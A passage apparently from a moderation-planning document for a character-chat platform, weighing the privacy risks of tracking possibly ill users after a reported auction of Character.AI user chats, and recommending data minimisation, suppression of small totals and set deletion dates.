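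This tracking creates records about people who may be ill, and Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that such records can be put up for sale. The company's privacy policy said that it didn't sell personal information for money. But according to Constantin (2026), in *42 attorneys general fight Character.AI's plan to auction users' chats*, the data for sale included chats about eating disorders, IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given flagged users. A moderation team has to assume that someone else could one day own its records.

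The platform should collect data about people only when data about characters isn't enough. Weekly totals are enough for most of the plan, and the team can suppress any total that covers only a handful of users. The platform shouldn't match usernames to follow people onto other services, even though this would give the best estimate of *m*, because people who left haven't agreed to continued tracking. Survey answers need the same protection as moderation records, and the team should set a date for deleting them before it sends the first invitation.
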